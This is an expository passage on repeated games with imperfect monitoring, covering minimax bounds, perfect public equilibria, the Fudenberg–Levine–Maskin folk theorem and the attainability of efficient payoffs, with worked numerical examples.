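If players 1 and 2 use pure actions, player 3's best reply is to guess correctly, so her pure minimax payoff is 1. If they can use a random draw that she does not see, they can make all three numbers equally likely, which holds her to her correlated minimax payoff of 1/3. They cannot reduce her payoff further, because guessing uniformly at random gives her 1/3 whatever they do.

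If players 1 and 2 mix independently, the lowest payoff they can hold player 3 to is 4/9. Let p and q be the probabilities that their respective hands are up. To hold player 3 below 4/9, they would need pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) each to be less than 4/9. They would also need exactly one hand to be up with probability less than 4/9, so the two products would have to add up to more than 5/9. But the square roots of the products add up to at most 1, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean. If each product is below 4/9, each square root is below 2/3, and the products then add up to less than 5/9.

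With only two players, the punisher has nobody to correlate with, so the mixed and correlated minimax payoffs are the same. From here on, "minimax payoff" without a qualifier means the independently mixed one.

### Why no PPE gives less

No PPE gives player i less than m_i, at any discount factor. After any public history h, the other players play independent mixed actions α₋ᵢ(h). Player i also observes h, so she can work out α₋ᵢ(h) and play a best reply to it. If she does this in every period, her expected payoff in each period is at least m_i, however the others respond to what she does, so her average payoff is also at least m_i. Her equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.

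A public draw does not weaken the bound, because player i sees the draw before she acts and the others still mix independently given its result. If nobody randomises in equilibrium, she knows what the others will do and gets at least her pure minimax payoff.

When the other players use private strategies, player i may not know which mixed actions they are about to use. She can still compute the probability of each combination of their actions, given what she has seen. Their actions may be correlated under these probabilities, so best responding guarantees her only her correlated minimax payoff. Wolitzky notes that this weaker bound holds in every sequential equilibrium, but the mixed minimax bound can fail.

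### How private strategies can push a player lower

The hand game shows how the mixed bound fails. Suppose everyone sees how many hands were up at the end of each period. Player 3's payoff depends only on her guess and this number, so she learns nothing further from it. But when exactly one hand was up, players 1 and 2 both know whose it was and player 3 does not. They now share a secret, which they can use in the next period:

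- After seeing one hand up, player 1 repeats her last action. Player 2 switches from his last action with probability 2/3 and otherwise repeats it.
- In the first period, and after seeing no hands or two hands up, each puts a hand up with probability 2/3, independently of the other.

After one hand was up, player 3 thinks it equally likely to have been player 1's or player 2's. If it was player 1's, two hands are up in the next period with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. If it was player 2's, no hands are up with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. To player 3, zero, one and two hands are therefore equally likely, and she can expect a payoff of only 1/3. If one hand is up again, players 1 and 2 know whose it was, but player 3 again does not. If no hands or two hands are up, player 3 can infer both their actions, and players 1 and 2 go back to independent mixing.

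Player 3's guesses do not affect later play, so she does best by guessing the most likely number each period. Players 1 and 2 always get 0, so they are willing to follow the rules. Player 3's average payoff in this equilibrium is 4/(9 + δ), or about 0.404 at δ = 0.9. No PPE can give her less than 4/9, but this equilibrium does at every positive discount factor.

A product structure makes such secrets impossible. Suppose everyone sees a separate noisy signal of each hand instead of the number of hands, and the two errors are independent. The players' private histories are then independent given the public signals, as they are under any product structure. So whatever private strategies the others use, player i expects their actions today to be independent of one another, and a best reply gives her at least m_i.

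This argument applies to every Nash equilibrium of a game with a product structure. It holds even if some signals are impossible after some actions, because it uses only histories that can occur while player i makes these replies.

Gossner and Hörner (2010), in *When is the lowest equilibrium payoff … equal to the minmax payoff?*, characterise the signal structures for which the two payoffs are equal whatever the stage-game payoffs are. Under an identifiability assumption, they also show that if the signals nearly satisfy this condition, the lowest equilibrium payoff is within a small distance of the minimax payoff, and this distance does not depend on the discount factor. Slightly correlated signals therefore cannot lower the bound by much, even if patient players collect them for a long time.

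### Giving the punishers a reason to punish

Whether patient players can actually get close to m_i depends on the punishers' incentives. In the score program, put a weight of −1 on player i and 0 on everyone else. The condition against creating value then becomes x_i(y) ≥ 0, so player i's continuation payoff may rise above v_i but not fall below it. Her incentive constraints give

v_i ≥ u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) + Σ_y π(y|a_i, α₋ᵢ) x_i(y) ≥ u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) for every a_i.

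Hence v_i is at least m_i. It equals m_i if the others play their minimax actions, player i plays a best reply and x_i(y) is 0 after every signal. She needs no reward or threat because a best reply already maximizes her stage-game payoff.

The punishers may well prefer other actions. Suppose that in the hand game, putting a hand up lowers its owner's payoff by 0.3, and the separate signal of each hand is right with probability 0.8. Players 1 and 2 would rather keep their hands down. One of them will put a hand up two thirds of the time only if she is indifferent between the two actions, so her continuation payoff has to be higher after an "up" signal by 0.3/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, measured in units of one period's payoff. The program sets no limit on these rewards because the punishers' payoffs have no weight.

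Fudenberg and Maskin faced a similar problem even with observable actions, because players see which action a punisher took but not the probabilities with which she chose it.

Individual full rank for the punishers guarantees that such rewards exist. Wolitzky's condition is that each player has a minimax profile at which everyone else has individual full rank. If no rewards can induce the minimax actions, the players can still play a static Nash equilibrium, which needs no rewards. The lowest v_i in the program is therefore never above player i's worst static Nash payoff.

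### Punishers do not always need full rank

If monitoring has a product structure and players observe their own payoffs, the program reaches m_i even if individual full rank fails. The proof replaces any unenforceable punishing action with an enforceable one that does the same harm.

1. *Find what matters to the others.* Start with a minimax profile in which player i plays a best reply. Let ρ_j be the distribution of punisher j's component of the signal. Every other player's realised payoff depends only on her own action and the signals, so punisher j's choice affects their expected payoffs only through ρ_j.

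2. *Let each punisher choose her favourite.* Of all the mixed actions that produce ρ_j, let punisher j use the one that gives her the highest stage-game payoff. Player i still gets the same payoff from each of her actions, so the punishers still hold her to m_i. All of them can switch at once, because one punisher's switch does not change which action is best for another.

3. *Enforce the new profile.* No punisher can now gain without changing the distribution of outcomes. By the test for enforceability, some continuation payoffs make each punisher's action optimal. Player i's own continuation payoffs stay constant.

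Suppose player 1 has the half-effort option from version B, at a cost of 0.6, and player 2 must now bet on player 1's signal. A bet on a good signal wins 0.3 or loses 0.7, and a bet on a bad one wins 0.7 or loses 0.3. Both bets are fair when the probability of a good signal is 0.7. At any other probability, one of them has a positive expected payoff, so player 2's minimax payoff is 0.

Half effort by player 1 produces a good signal with probability 0.7, which holds player 2 to 0. It is unenforceable because mixing evenly between working and shirking produces the same signal distribution and gives player 1 a higher stage payoff. That mixture also holds player 2 to 0, and it is enforceable because a reward of 2.5 for a good signal leaves player 1 indifferent between working and shirking, and she prefers either to half effort. Player 2's bound is therefore still 0, even though individual full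 rank fails.

The published theorems assume more than the replacement argument does. According to the 2005 memo *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)*, the minimax version of the 1994 theorem adds individual full rank at all pure profiles to the other hypotheses. Cavounidis and colleagues also assume individual full rank to extend their own folk theorem to product structures. Wolitzky drops every full rank assumption for games with a product structure and known own payoffs, but only for payoffs above those of a static Nash equilibrium. These are sufficient conditions, so they are consistent with the replacement argument, which shows that the minimax bound itself does not require full rank in these games.

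The argument requires that players observe their own payoffs. Suppose player 1 can reduce player 2's payoff from 1 to 0 by giving up 0.1 of his own payoff, and no signal depends on whether he does so. Player 2's minimax payoff is 0, but nobody can reward player 1 for the harm, so he never does it and player 2 gets 1 in every equilibrium.

The product structure matters too. As long as nobody tries to steal, a sleeping guard produces the same signals as an alert one. But replacing alertness with sleep would make theft more profitable, so step 2 fails. The guard and the thief can sometimes avoid this problem. If the guard is awake just often enough to make the thief indifferent between stealing and not stealing, the thief can occasionally attempt a theft without lowering his expected payoff, and the attempt reveals whether the guard was awake.

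### When punishing hurts the punishers just as much

The program allows a punisher's continuation payoff to change while the victim's stays the same. This is impossible in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, where everyone gets 1 if all choose the same number and 0 otherwise, because the players' payoffs are always equal. Even though the players observe one another's actions, which is the most informative product structure possible, the lowest equilibrium payoff is well above the minimax payoff.

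The minimax payoff is 0, since players 1 and 2 can choose different numbers and player 3 cannot match both. But whatever mixed actions the players use, one of them can match the other two with probability at least 1/4. It follows, as in the second round of the score program, that no equilibrium gives less than 1/4. The players can get exactly 1/4 at every discount factor by mixing evenly in every period, because even mixing is a static Nash equilibrium.

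Only the exact equality of the payoffs keeps very patient players from having equilibria with lower payoffs. Suppose each player also gets a bonus of 0.01 whenever she chooses 1. The set of feasible payoffs then has three dimensions, and each player's minimax payoff is 0.01. By Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, sufficiently patient players can have equilibria in which everyone gets only slightly more than 0.01. The smaller the bonus, the more patient they have to be, because only the bonus can reward a punisher separately from her victim.

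### Effective minimax

To find the right bound for games like this one, Quan Wen introduced the effective minimax payoff in 1994. Two players have equivalent payoffs if one's payoff is always a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's. Wen's definition changes who can respond to the punishment. In the ordinary minimax, only player i replies optimally. In the effective minimax, the others choose a profile to keep player i's payoff low, but any one player whose payoffs are equivalent to hers, or player i herself, can then change action to raise it:

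min over α of max over j and a_j of u_i(a_j, α₋ⱼ),

where j ranges over player i and the players with payoffs equivalent to hers. In the three-player game this is 1/4.

Wen assumed that players can observe one another's mixing probabilities. In *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, Fudenberg and colleagues show that the bound can be higher if players see only the realised actions. In their example, player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. Players 1 and 2 each receive the payoff below, and player 3 receives its negative.

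| | L and A | R and A | L and B | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **D** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

By Wen's definition, player 1's effective minimax is 2.5. Players 1 and 2 choose U and L, while player 3 mixes evenly between A and B. Changing to D or to R would give an average of 2.5. But player 3 gets 0 from A and −4 from B, so she will not mix unless her continuation payoff is 4 lower after A. Player 1's payoff is always the negative of player 3's, so player 1's continuation payoff must be 4 higher after A. That continuation payoff also cannot fall below the payoff the players are trying to enforce, so player 1 gets at least 4 whichever action player 3 takes.

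The players can punish player 1 more effectively if player 3 chooses A. If players 1 and 2 play U and L, the most either can then get by changing action is 3, which is the true effective minimax. Fudenberg and colleagues obtain this value by adding a condition to Wen's definition. The maximum must also cover every action played with positive probability by any player whose payoffs are exactly opposed to player i's.

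In games with observed actions, the limit set of equilibrium payoffs consists of all feasible payoff vectors that give each player at least her effective minimax, provided some feasible vector gives every player strictly more than that. If no two players have equivalent payoffs, the effective minimax equals the ordinary one, even when the feasible set has fewer dimensions than there are players. For example, when three players divide a fixed sum, the feasible set has only two dimensions, but a punisher can still gain at the third player's expense while the punished player's payoff stays low.

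## The folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin for product-structure games

The 1994 theorem has two versions, which differ in how low a player's payoff can go. In the Nash-threat version, the worst she faces is a static Nash equilibrium, which players will play without further incentives. In the minimax-threat version, the others can hold her close to her minimax payoff m_i, which may be lower than her Nash payoff, but they may need rewards for doing so. In the partnership, the lower bound is the same in both versions, because the static equilibrium SS gives each partner her minimax payoff of 0.

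### What each version assumes

The memo *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* lists the conditions for two versions of the folk theorem. The Nash-threat version holds if every pure profile is pairwise identifiable, or if at least one profile, possibly mixed, has pairwise full rank. Sufficiently patient players can then obtain any payoff vector that gives everyone more than a static Nash equilibrium does, except vectors that would require players to destroy their own payoffs in secret. The minimax-threat version also requires individual full rank at every pure profile.

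A single profile with pairwise full rank is enough because players can mix a little of it into any other profile. Suppose each player follows her part of an efficient profile with probability 1 − t and her part of the full-rank profile with probability t. The mixture has pairwise full rank if certain determinants, which are polynomials in t, are not zero. They are not zero at t = 1, so they have only finitely many zeros, and there are full-rank mixtures with t arbitrarily close to 0. As Cavounidis and colleagues note, mixing enlarges the set of detectable deviations. According to the memo, almost every game has a full-rank profile if there are at least as many outcomes as the combined number of actions of any two players.

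Without a product structure, the proof needs a general way to balance one player's gains against another's losses, which Lemma 5.5 of the 1994 paper provides. The lemma states that if a pure profile is enforceable and pairwise identifiable for all pairs of players, it is orthogonally enforceable in every direction with at least two non-zero weights. Songzi Du found a mistake in the original proof, and Fudenberg and colleagues published a correct one in their erratum. Balanced transfers between two players can fail to exist only if the players have profitable changes in behaviour whose effects on the outcome distribution cancel out. Under pairwise identifiability, the effects can cancel only if each is zero. At least one player would then have a profitable deviation that nobody could detect, which enforceability rules out.

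Fudenberg and Levine treated product structures separately in 1989. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes individual full rank and describes M as the set of payoff vectors in the feasible set V that satisfy a lower and an upper bound on each player's payoff. The scores when only that player's weight is non-zero give these bounds. If all players are patient, the bounds are her minimax payoff and her highest stage-game payoff, so M is V*, the set of feasible payoff vectors that give every player at least her minimax payoff.

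### Why efficient profiles are enforceable

When players observe their own payoffs, efficient pure profiles can be enforced without a rank condition. Take a pure profile a whose payoffs lie on the Pareto frontier, and suppose player i had a deviation that raised her payoff without changing the distribution of the outcome y. Every other player j receives r_j(a_j, y), which depends only on j's own action and the outcome. Neither a_j nor the distribution of y changes, so j's expected payoff stays the same. Player i would gain and nobody would lose, which is impossible on the frontier. An efficient pure profile therefore has no undetectable profitable deviation, and by the duality test some continuation payoffs enforce it.

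The half-effort option in version B fits this argument. If player 1 makes half an effort and player 2 works, the payoffs are (2.4, 0.5) when half effort costs 0.6 and (2.6, 0.5) when it costs 0.4. The frontier between EE and SE passes through (2.5, 0.5). At the higher cost, the profile lies just inside the frontier and half effort is unenforceable, while at the lower cost the profile is efficient and half effort is enforceable.

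Profiles away from the frontier need not be enforceable, so the theorem excludes those that are not. Let F be the smallest closed convex set that contains u(α) for every enforceable profile α. F contains the payoffs of every static Nash equilibrium and the whole Pareto frontier, because every point on the frontier is an average of payoffs from efficient pure profiles. If every pure profile has individual full rank, F is all of V.

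The theorem for these games is as follows.

*Suppose monitoring has a product structure and players observe their own payoffs. For every payoff vector v in the interior of F with v_i > m_i for all i, there is a δ̄ < 1 such that v belongs to E(δ) for every δ > δ̄.*

If every pure profile has individual full rank, this is the minimax-threat theorem. The Nash-threat theorem covers only the vectors that also give each player more than some static equilibrium does. Neither version needs full rank for payoffs in F, because punishers can replace an unenforceable action with an enforceable one that does the same harm.

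### The proof

1. *Find M.* If at least two weights are non-zero, the product structure makes every enforceable profile orthogonally enforceable, so k*(λ) is the highest weighted total in F. These directions alone cut out F. If the only non-zero weight is a positive one on player i, start from the profile that gives her the most. The others can replace any unenforceable actions in it just as punishers can, without changing her payoff or her best reply, so the score is her highest feasible payoff. If the only non-zero weight is a −1 on player i, the score is −m_i. M is therefore the part of F that gives each player at least m_i.

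2. *Draw a ball around the target.* Since v is in the interior of M, so is a small enough ball W with centre v and radius r. For two players W is a disc. If W is self-generating, all of it lies in E(δ), including v.

3. *Deliver a point on the surface.* Let b be a point on the surface of W and λ the direction from v to b, scaled to length one, so that b = v + rλ. Since b is in the interior of M, its weighted total λ·b is below k*(λ). The players can therefore use a profile α and continuation changes x(y) that satisfy the score program and deliver some v* with λ·v* > λ·b. Call the difference η. To deliver b instead of v*, subtract the same vector v* − b after every signal:

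 z(y) = x(y) − (v* − b).

Subtracting a constant leaves incentives unchanged. Since λ·x(y) ≤ 0, we have λ·z(y) ≤ −η for every y. The continuation payoffs are w(y) = b + τz(y), where τ = (1 − δ)/δ.

4. *Check that the continuation payoffs stay in the ball.* The squared distance from the centre to w(y) is

 |rλ + τz(y)|² ≤ r² − 2rητ + τ²|z(y)|².

This is at most r² as long as τ ≤ 2rη/|z(y)|². The bound on τ is fixed and positive, and τ goes to zero as δ approaches 1, so sufficiently patient players can achieve b with continuation payoffs from W.

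5. *Cover the rest of the ball.* The same α and x(y) also work for all points of W close enough to b, because there is slack in the inequalities. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the surface. The remaining points all lie at least some distance s below it. For any such point p, the players choose a static Nash equilibrium with payoffs e and promise p + τ(p − e) whatever the signal. The promise stays in W once τ|p − e| ≤ s. Each of these finitely many conditions holds for all δ close enough to 1, so a single δ̄ satisfies them all. Above it, W is self-generating.

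Step 4 depends on the curvature of W. The continuation payoffs lie below the tangent to W at b, at a depth of order 1 − δ. At depth d, a ball of radius r leaves sideways room of about √(2rd), which here is of order √(1 − δ). Incentives require sideways moves only of order 1 − δ, so as δ approaches 1, the room shrinks far more slowly than the moves that have to fit into it. For example, when 1 − δ is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01.

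Fudenberg and Levine credit Hitoshi Matsushima with observing that smoothness has this effect. Early versions of the proof used sets whose boundaries have continuous second derivatives. Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 2007 that it is enough for each boundary point to have only one tangent, and that the proof extends easily to games with infinitely many pure actions.

### The partnership with separate signals

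In version B, individual full rank holds at every profile, so F is the whole rhombus V. Minimax payoffs are 0, so the theorem covers every point inside the region with corners (0,0), (8/3,0), (2,2) and (0,8/3). Wolitzky gives conditions under which the minimax-threat theorem holds even if only strict equilibria are allowed, meaning those where each player strictly prefers her prescribed action. Version B meets these conditions because every signal can occur under every action profile and shirking is a pure minimax action.

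The point (1.8, 1.8) illustrates steps 3 and 4. The disc with centre (1.5, 1.5) that passes through it has a radius of about 0.424. To deliver (1.8, 1.8), both partners work and use the balanced transfers of 2.5, with 0.2 subtracted from each player's continuation change. At δ = 0.99, their continuation payoffs are about (1.798, 1.798) if the signals agree and (1.823, 1.773) if only player 1's is good. Both vectors lie in the disc, though the second is only just inside, at a distance of 0.423 from the centre. At δ = 0.95, the same plan gives (1.921, 1.658) if only player 1's signal is good, which is outside the disc.

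A set with corners can fail at every discount factor. Suppose W has the same shape as the region above but is 5% smaller, with its top corner at (1.9, 1.9). Any continuation payoff in W that gives one partner 1 more than at the corner must give the other at least 3 less. The least wasteful way to deter shirking is then to take about 2.7 from a player whose signal alone was bad and give a third of it to her partner. The partners lose the rest, which comes to 0.32 per period in total, but the total payoff at (1.9, 1.9) is only 0.2 below that at (2, 2). Greater patience does not help, because it shrinks all the changes in continuation payoffs in proportion and the corner has the same shape at every scale.

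Patient partners can still reach payoffs of (1.9, 1.9), because that point is the centre of a small disc inside the region. The disc's boundary is nearly flat at the top, so a small move along it gives one partner almost exactly what the other loses.

### Patience depends on the target

For each payoff vector, the theorem gives a δ̄ that may depend on that vector. A target closer to the boundary of M generally needs a higher δ̄, because the ball must be smaller and there is less slack η.

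For any closed set of targets in the interior of M, Fudenberg and colleagues show that a single δ̄ works for every target in the set. They surround the set's convex hull with a thin margin of constant width, which rounds off any corners, and prove that the enlarged set is self-generating. The largest gap between E(δ) and M therefore shrinks to zero as δ rises towards 1.

No single δ̄ below 1 works for the whole interior in version B. The partners have no room for transfers at (2,2), so it is not in E(δ) at any δ below 1. Since E(δ) is closed, it must also exclude some region around (2,2). This region shrinks as the partners become more patient but never vanishes. In *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring*, van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015) accordingly describe the folk theorem as a result about *nearly* efficient payoffs for players who may need to be arbitrarily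 patient.

### If the payoffs lie on a line or a plane

If two players' attainable payoffs all lie on a line, or three players' all lie in a plane, M has no interior and the theorem covers no payoff vector. The proof fails because incentives may require continuation payoffs outside the line or plane. The partners in version B have this problem if they insist on equal payoffs after every history, which limits each of them to 1.75.

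Fudenberg and Maskin called games with observable actions "quite degenerate" if discounting makes the folk theorem fail in them. An arbitrarily small change in payoffs, like the bonus of 0.01 in their matching game, often adds the missing dimension to the set of feasible payoffs.

### Payoffs that require secret burning

Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to join a project. On average, each gets 2 if both join and 0 if neither does. If only one joins, he loses 1 on average and the other gets 0. As in version B, both see a separate signal about each neighbour, which is good with probability 0.9 if he joins and 0.5 if he does not. Each also observes his own payoff. If he joins, he receives 2.75 when the other's signal is good and −4.75 when it is bad. If he stays out, he receives 0.

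Now suppose each neighbour can also burn 2 of his own money, which changes no signal. This enlarges the feasible set. For example, if both join and neighbour 1 burns, the payoffs are (0,2). The feasible payoff vectors that give both neighbours at least their minimax payoff of 0 now fill the square with corners (0,0), (2,0), (2,2) and (0,2).

Yet nobody burns money in any Nash equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. A neighbour who was about to burn money could keep it and afterwards act as if he had burned it. The other neighbour would see the same signals. Even if his strategy is private, it can depend only on what he sees and on his own actions, so he would respond in the same way. The first neighbour would therefore gain 2 in that period and lose nothing later.

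Equilibrium payoffs must therefore be feasible without burning. They lie in the region with corners (0,0), (2/3,0), (2,2) and (0,2/3), which has a third of the square's area. The vector (1.5, 0.5), for instance, cannot be an equilibrium payoff, because neighbour 1 can get at most 1 when neighbour 2 gets 0.5. All four profiles without burning are enforceable, so the theorem applies to this smaller region and patient neighbours can achieve every point inside it.

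This game has a product structure and observed own payoffs, and (1.5, 0.5) gives both neighbours more than the static equilibrium where both stay out. Wolitzky's remark that the Nash-threat theorem needs no full rank assumption in such games must therefore be restricted to payoffs in F. The memo's summary of the version with pairwise identifiability needs the same restriction, because product structure makes every profile pairwise identifiable.

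The problem would disappear if each neighbour's component of the signal also included a noisy record that was slightly more likely to show a loss after he burned money. Every pure profile would then have individual full rank, and patient neighbours could reach any point in the interior of the whole square. An equilibrium could then include the threat of having to burn money, because the others could reward a neighbour when his record suggested he had done it.

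The dimension condition also has to apply to F. If joining alone cost nothing, the neighbours would always get equal payoffs unless someone burned money. The square would still be two-dimensional, but all equilibrium payoffs would lie on the line from (0,0) to (2,2).

### If a partner's effort leaves no trace

The argument for efficient profiles fails if players do not observe their own payoffs. Suppose player 1's signal in version B were good with probability 0.9 whether or not she worked, but the payoff table stayed the same. Monitoring would still have a product structure. Player 2 would gain 3 on average from player 1's effort, but nothing player 2 observed would depend on that effort.

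EE is still efficient, but player 1 can now shirk and raise her payoff by 1 without changing any signal. Her gain comes at player 2's expense, so efficiency no longer rules out such a deviation. Player 1 shirks in every equilibrium. Player 2 can then get at most 0, and only by shirking too, so the partners get (0,0) however patient they are.

### If some players care only about today

The theorem also assumes that every player values the future. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which a patient player 1 faces a new player 2 each period. Each player 2 sees past signals but cares only about her payoff in the current period.

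| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −100 |
| **D** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Player 1 does best when player 2 chooses L, which she will do only if he plays D with probability between 1/2 and 100/101. She would prefer R if he were certain to play D, and M if he played U too often. Player 1 must therefore randomise, so his continuation payoff must offset the extra 2 that U gives him today.

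If everyone sees his action, his continuation payoff can fall only after U, and he can average up to 2. If people instead see a signal of his action that is wrong with probability ε, his continuation payoff must fall by 2/(1 − 2ε), in units of one period's payoff, after a signal of U to offset the gain from playing U. He suffers this loss with probability ε when he plays D, so his best average payoff is 2 − 2ε/(1 − 2ε). This is 1.75 when ε is 0.1, even if he is almost perfectly patient.

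Player 1's patience alone is not enough, even when the signals have a product structure and individual full rank, as they do here. His expected losses after false signals of U are wasted unless another player receives them, and player 2 cannot receive them through future play because he plays for only one period. Fudenberg and Levine note that if player 2 were also patient, the limiting set of equilibrium payoffs would be the same as with observed actions.

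### Many equilibria and no prediction

Rasmusen (1992) sums up the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. In version B, the players' total payoff can be anything from 0 to almost 4. When the payoffs are near (8/3, 0), player 2 works in nearly every period and player 1 in only about a third of them, yet player 2 gets hardly more than she would if both always shirked. She accepts this because, given player 1's strategy, she would get even less if she refused.

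A payoff vector does not determine how the players behave either. At δ = 0.9, partners in version B can average 1.5 each by responding to each other's signals. If they were a little more patient, they could also average 1.5 each by using a public coin to choose, once and for all, between the symmetric equilibrium with payoffs of 1.75 and permanent shirking. In the first case they would keep switching between work and shirking. In the second, some pairs would cooperate for a long time and others would never start.

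Economists who apply the theorem therefore have to add an assumption about which equilibrium the players expect. Wolitzky notes that they sometimes implicitly assume players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium if one exists. The theorem does not support that assumption, and it is consistent with patient partners shirking for years.

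## The Pareto frontier as the upper bound

No equilibrium can give players a payoff vector outside the feasible set V, so the Pareto frontier of V is an upper bound at every discount factor. Equilibrium payoffs approach a vector on the frontier if they converge to it as δ tends to 1, and attain it if it belongs to E(δ) for some δ below 1. The folk theorem is about approaching the frontier. In version B, it implies that sufficiently patient partners can get 1.99 or 1.999 each, but it doesn't establish whether they can ever get exactly 2. Wolitzky remarks that exact efficiency is usually unattainable with noisy monitoring.

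### Why the partners never get exactly (2,2)

Suppose (2,2) were an equilibrium payoff in version B at some δ. By promise keeping, it would be a weighted average of today's stage-game payoffs and the continuation payoffs after the four possible pairs of signals. All of these vectors lie in V, and (2,2) is a corner of V, so it is not an average of other points in V. Today's payoffs must therefore be (2,2), which only EE gives. Every pair of signals can occur when both players work, so every continuation payoff must also be (2,2). The signals then have no effect on future payoffs, so a player who shirks today gains 1 − δ and loses nothing later.

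Private strategies do not help the partners average exactly 2 each. That would require both to work after every sequence of signals, and either could then get 3 by shirking in every period.

The argument extends to any game in which every outcome can occur under every action profile. In such a game, a corner of V is a PPE payoff only if it is a static Nash equilibrium payoff.

### Testing a flat piece of the frontier

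The rest of the frontier in version B consists of two straight edges. A point in the middle of an edge is an average of other efficient points, so the partners might be able to reward one player at the other's expense by moving along the edge. In *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, Fudenberg and colleagues give a test for whether this works:

1. Keep only the action profiles whose stage-game payoffs lie on the flat piece.
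2. Solve the score program for these profiles, requiring all continuation payoffs to lie on the line or plane that contains the piece and using only directions along it.
3. If the result has a lower dimension, repeat the calculation within the smaller space, as for games whose payoffs have too few dimensions.

If any points survive, sufficiently patient players can attain every point in the interior of the surviving set (or the point itself, if only one is left). If none survive and every outcome can occur under these profiles, no point of the flat piece is a PPE payoff at any δ below 1. Considering only the flat piece excludes no relevant equilibria in that case, because a point on it can only be an average of other points on it.

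The edge from (2,2) to (3,−1) satisfies 3v_1 + v_2 = 8. In the stage game, 3u_1 + u_2 equals 8 times the probability that player 2 works, so on this edge player 2 must work for certain, while player 1 may work, shirk or mix.

Suppose the partners could attain some points on this edge, and consider the one that is best for player 2. Its continuation payoffs are also equilibrium payoffs on the edge, so none of them can give player 2 more. The change in player 2's payoff from this point, measured in units of one period's payoff, therefore satisfies x_2(y) ≤ 0 after every signal y. Along the edge, player 2 loses three times what player 1 gains, so x_2(y) = −3x_1(y).

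If both players work today, player 1 needs an incentive. Her x_1 must be 1/(p − q) = 2.5 higher on average after a good signal about her than after a bad one, which makes x_2 lower by 7.5. Since x_2 is never positive, it must average −7.5 or less after a good signal about player 1, and that signal occurs with probability p = 0.9. Player 2 therefore gets at most

2 − 3p/(p − q) = 2 − 6.75 = −4.75.

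The lowest v_2 anywhere on the edge is −1, so the partners cannot begin with EE.

Letting player 1 mix does not help. If she shirks with probability m, player 2's stage-game payoff falls to 2 − 3m. A good signal about player 1 also becomes less likely, which reduces player 2's expected loss to 7.5(0.9 − 0.4m) = 6.75 − 3m. Both fall by 3m, so the limit is still −4.75.

If player 1 shirks for certain, only player 2 needs an incentive. Player 2 gets −1 today and has to lose a further 2.5 after a bad signal about her own work, which happens one time in ten. This leaves her with at most −1.25.

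| What player 1 does while player 2 works | Player 2's payoff today | Highest v_2 the program allows |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 2 | −4.75 |
| Shirks with probability m, between 0 and 1 | 2 − 3m | −4.75 |
| Shirks | −1 | −1.25 |

Every limit is below −1, so no point on this edge is an equilibrium payoff. By symmetry, neither is any point on the other edge. The partners in version B come arbitrarily close to the frontier without reaching it. More accurate signals would not change this as long as 0 < q < p < 1, because the ratio p/(p − q) is then greater than 1 and the limit for EE stays below −1.

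A shorter argument also works for this game. Payoffs on the edge require player 2 to work after every sequence of signals. Player 1 then has no reason ever to work, since she can get 3 in every period by shirking. But if she always shirks, player 2 gets −1 and would do better to shirk too. The test is useful in games without such a shortcut.

### Punishments that never have to happen

These proofs depend on every signal being possible when the players follow their strategies. Suppose instead that p = 1, so a player who works always gets a good signal, and q is still 0.5. A bad signal is then proof of shirking, and the partners can work until the first bad signal and shirk forever after it. Shirking once gives at most 3(1 − δ) + δ(0.5 × 2), so neither gains by shirking if δ is at least 1/2. Each gets exactly 2 because they never have to carry out the punishment.

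If p is 0.999 instead, the partners can get very close to (2,2) but cannot attain it at any δ. A bad signal will eventually occur by chance, and any punishment that follows lowers their payoff.

Fudenberg and colleagues adapt their test to outcomes that never occur in equilibrium. Players may respond to such outcomes with inefficient continuation payoffs, so the adapted test drops the incentive constraint for any deviation that sometimes produces one. It keeps the constraint for deviations that produce only outcomes that also occur in equilibrium. If this weaker test leaves no payoffs, no PPE attains any point of the flat piece. Otherwise, patient players can attain any point in the interior of the set it leaves that gives everyone strictly more than some vector in the limit set of equilibrium payoffs. They can use that vector as the threat.

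### Paying in money

Observable money payments make exact efficiency possible in version B without making the signals more accurate. In Wolitzky's arrangement, a player with a bad signal pays her partner 1/(p − q), or 2.5, and each player gets exactly 2 if δ is at least 5/9.

The corner argument fails here because payments between the partners change which payoffs are feasible. Without payments, any vector that gives player 1 more than 2 has a total below 4. If the partners can pay each other, they can both work and divide their total of 4 however they like, so (2,2) becomes a point in the middle of a straight line. They also don't have to change their future play after a bad signal, because they can respond with a payment in the same period.

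The arrangement also punishes a bad signal less harshly than a refusal to pay. A bad signal may be bad luck, so it triggers only a payment, which the other partner receives in full. Both partners can see a refusal to pay, so they can threaten to destroy their whole relationship over it without ever having to carry out the threat. Wolitzky notes that a larger payment would also give the partners an incentive to work, but they would have to be more patient to be willing to pay it.

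Payments between the partners do not fix version A, where both must lose 2.5 after a bad signal. One partner receives whatever the other pays, so their total payoff is still limited to 3.5.

Chan and Zhang (2016), in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals*, obtain a weaker conclusion in a much wider class of games. Their players receive private signals, but can talk and make side-payments. Sufficiently patient players can get close to efficiency if they observe their own payoffs, the efficient stage-game outcome is unique, and every combination of signals can occur. This holds even if some deviations are statistically undetectable.

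### Cartels that trade market share

Firms in a cartel may want to avoid paying each other, because the payments could serve as evidence against them. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) shows that two firms can sometimes collude with exact efficiency by trading future market share instead. Each firm privately learns its costs every period, and the costs are independent across firms and over time. The firms report their costs and then set prices, which are public. Total profit is highest if the firm with lower costs serves the market at the monopoly price, but a firm with high costs is tempted to report low ones.

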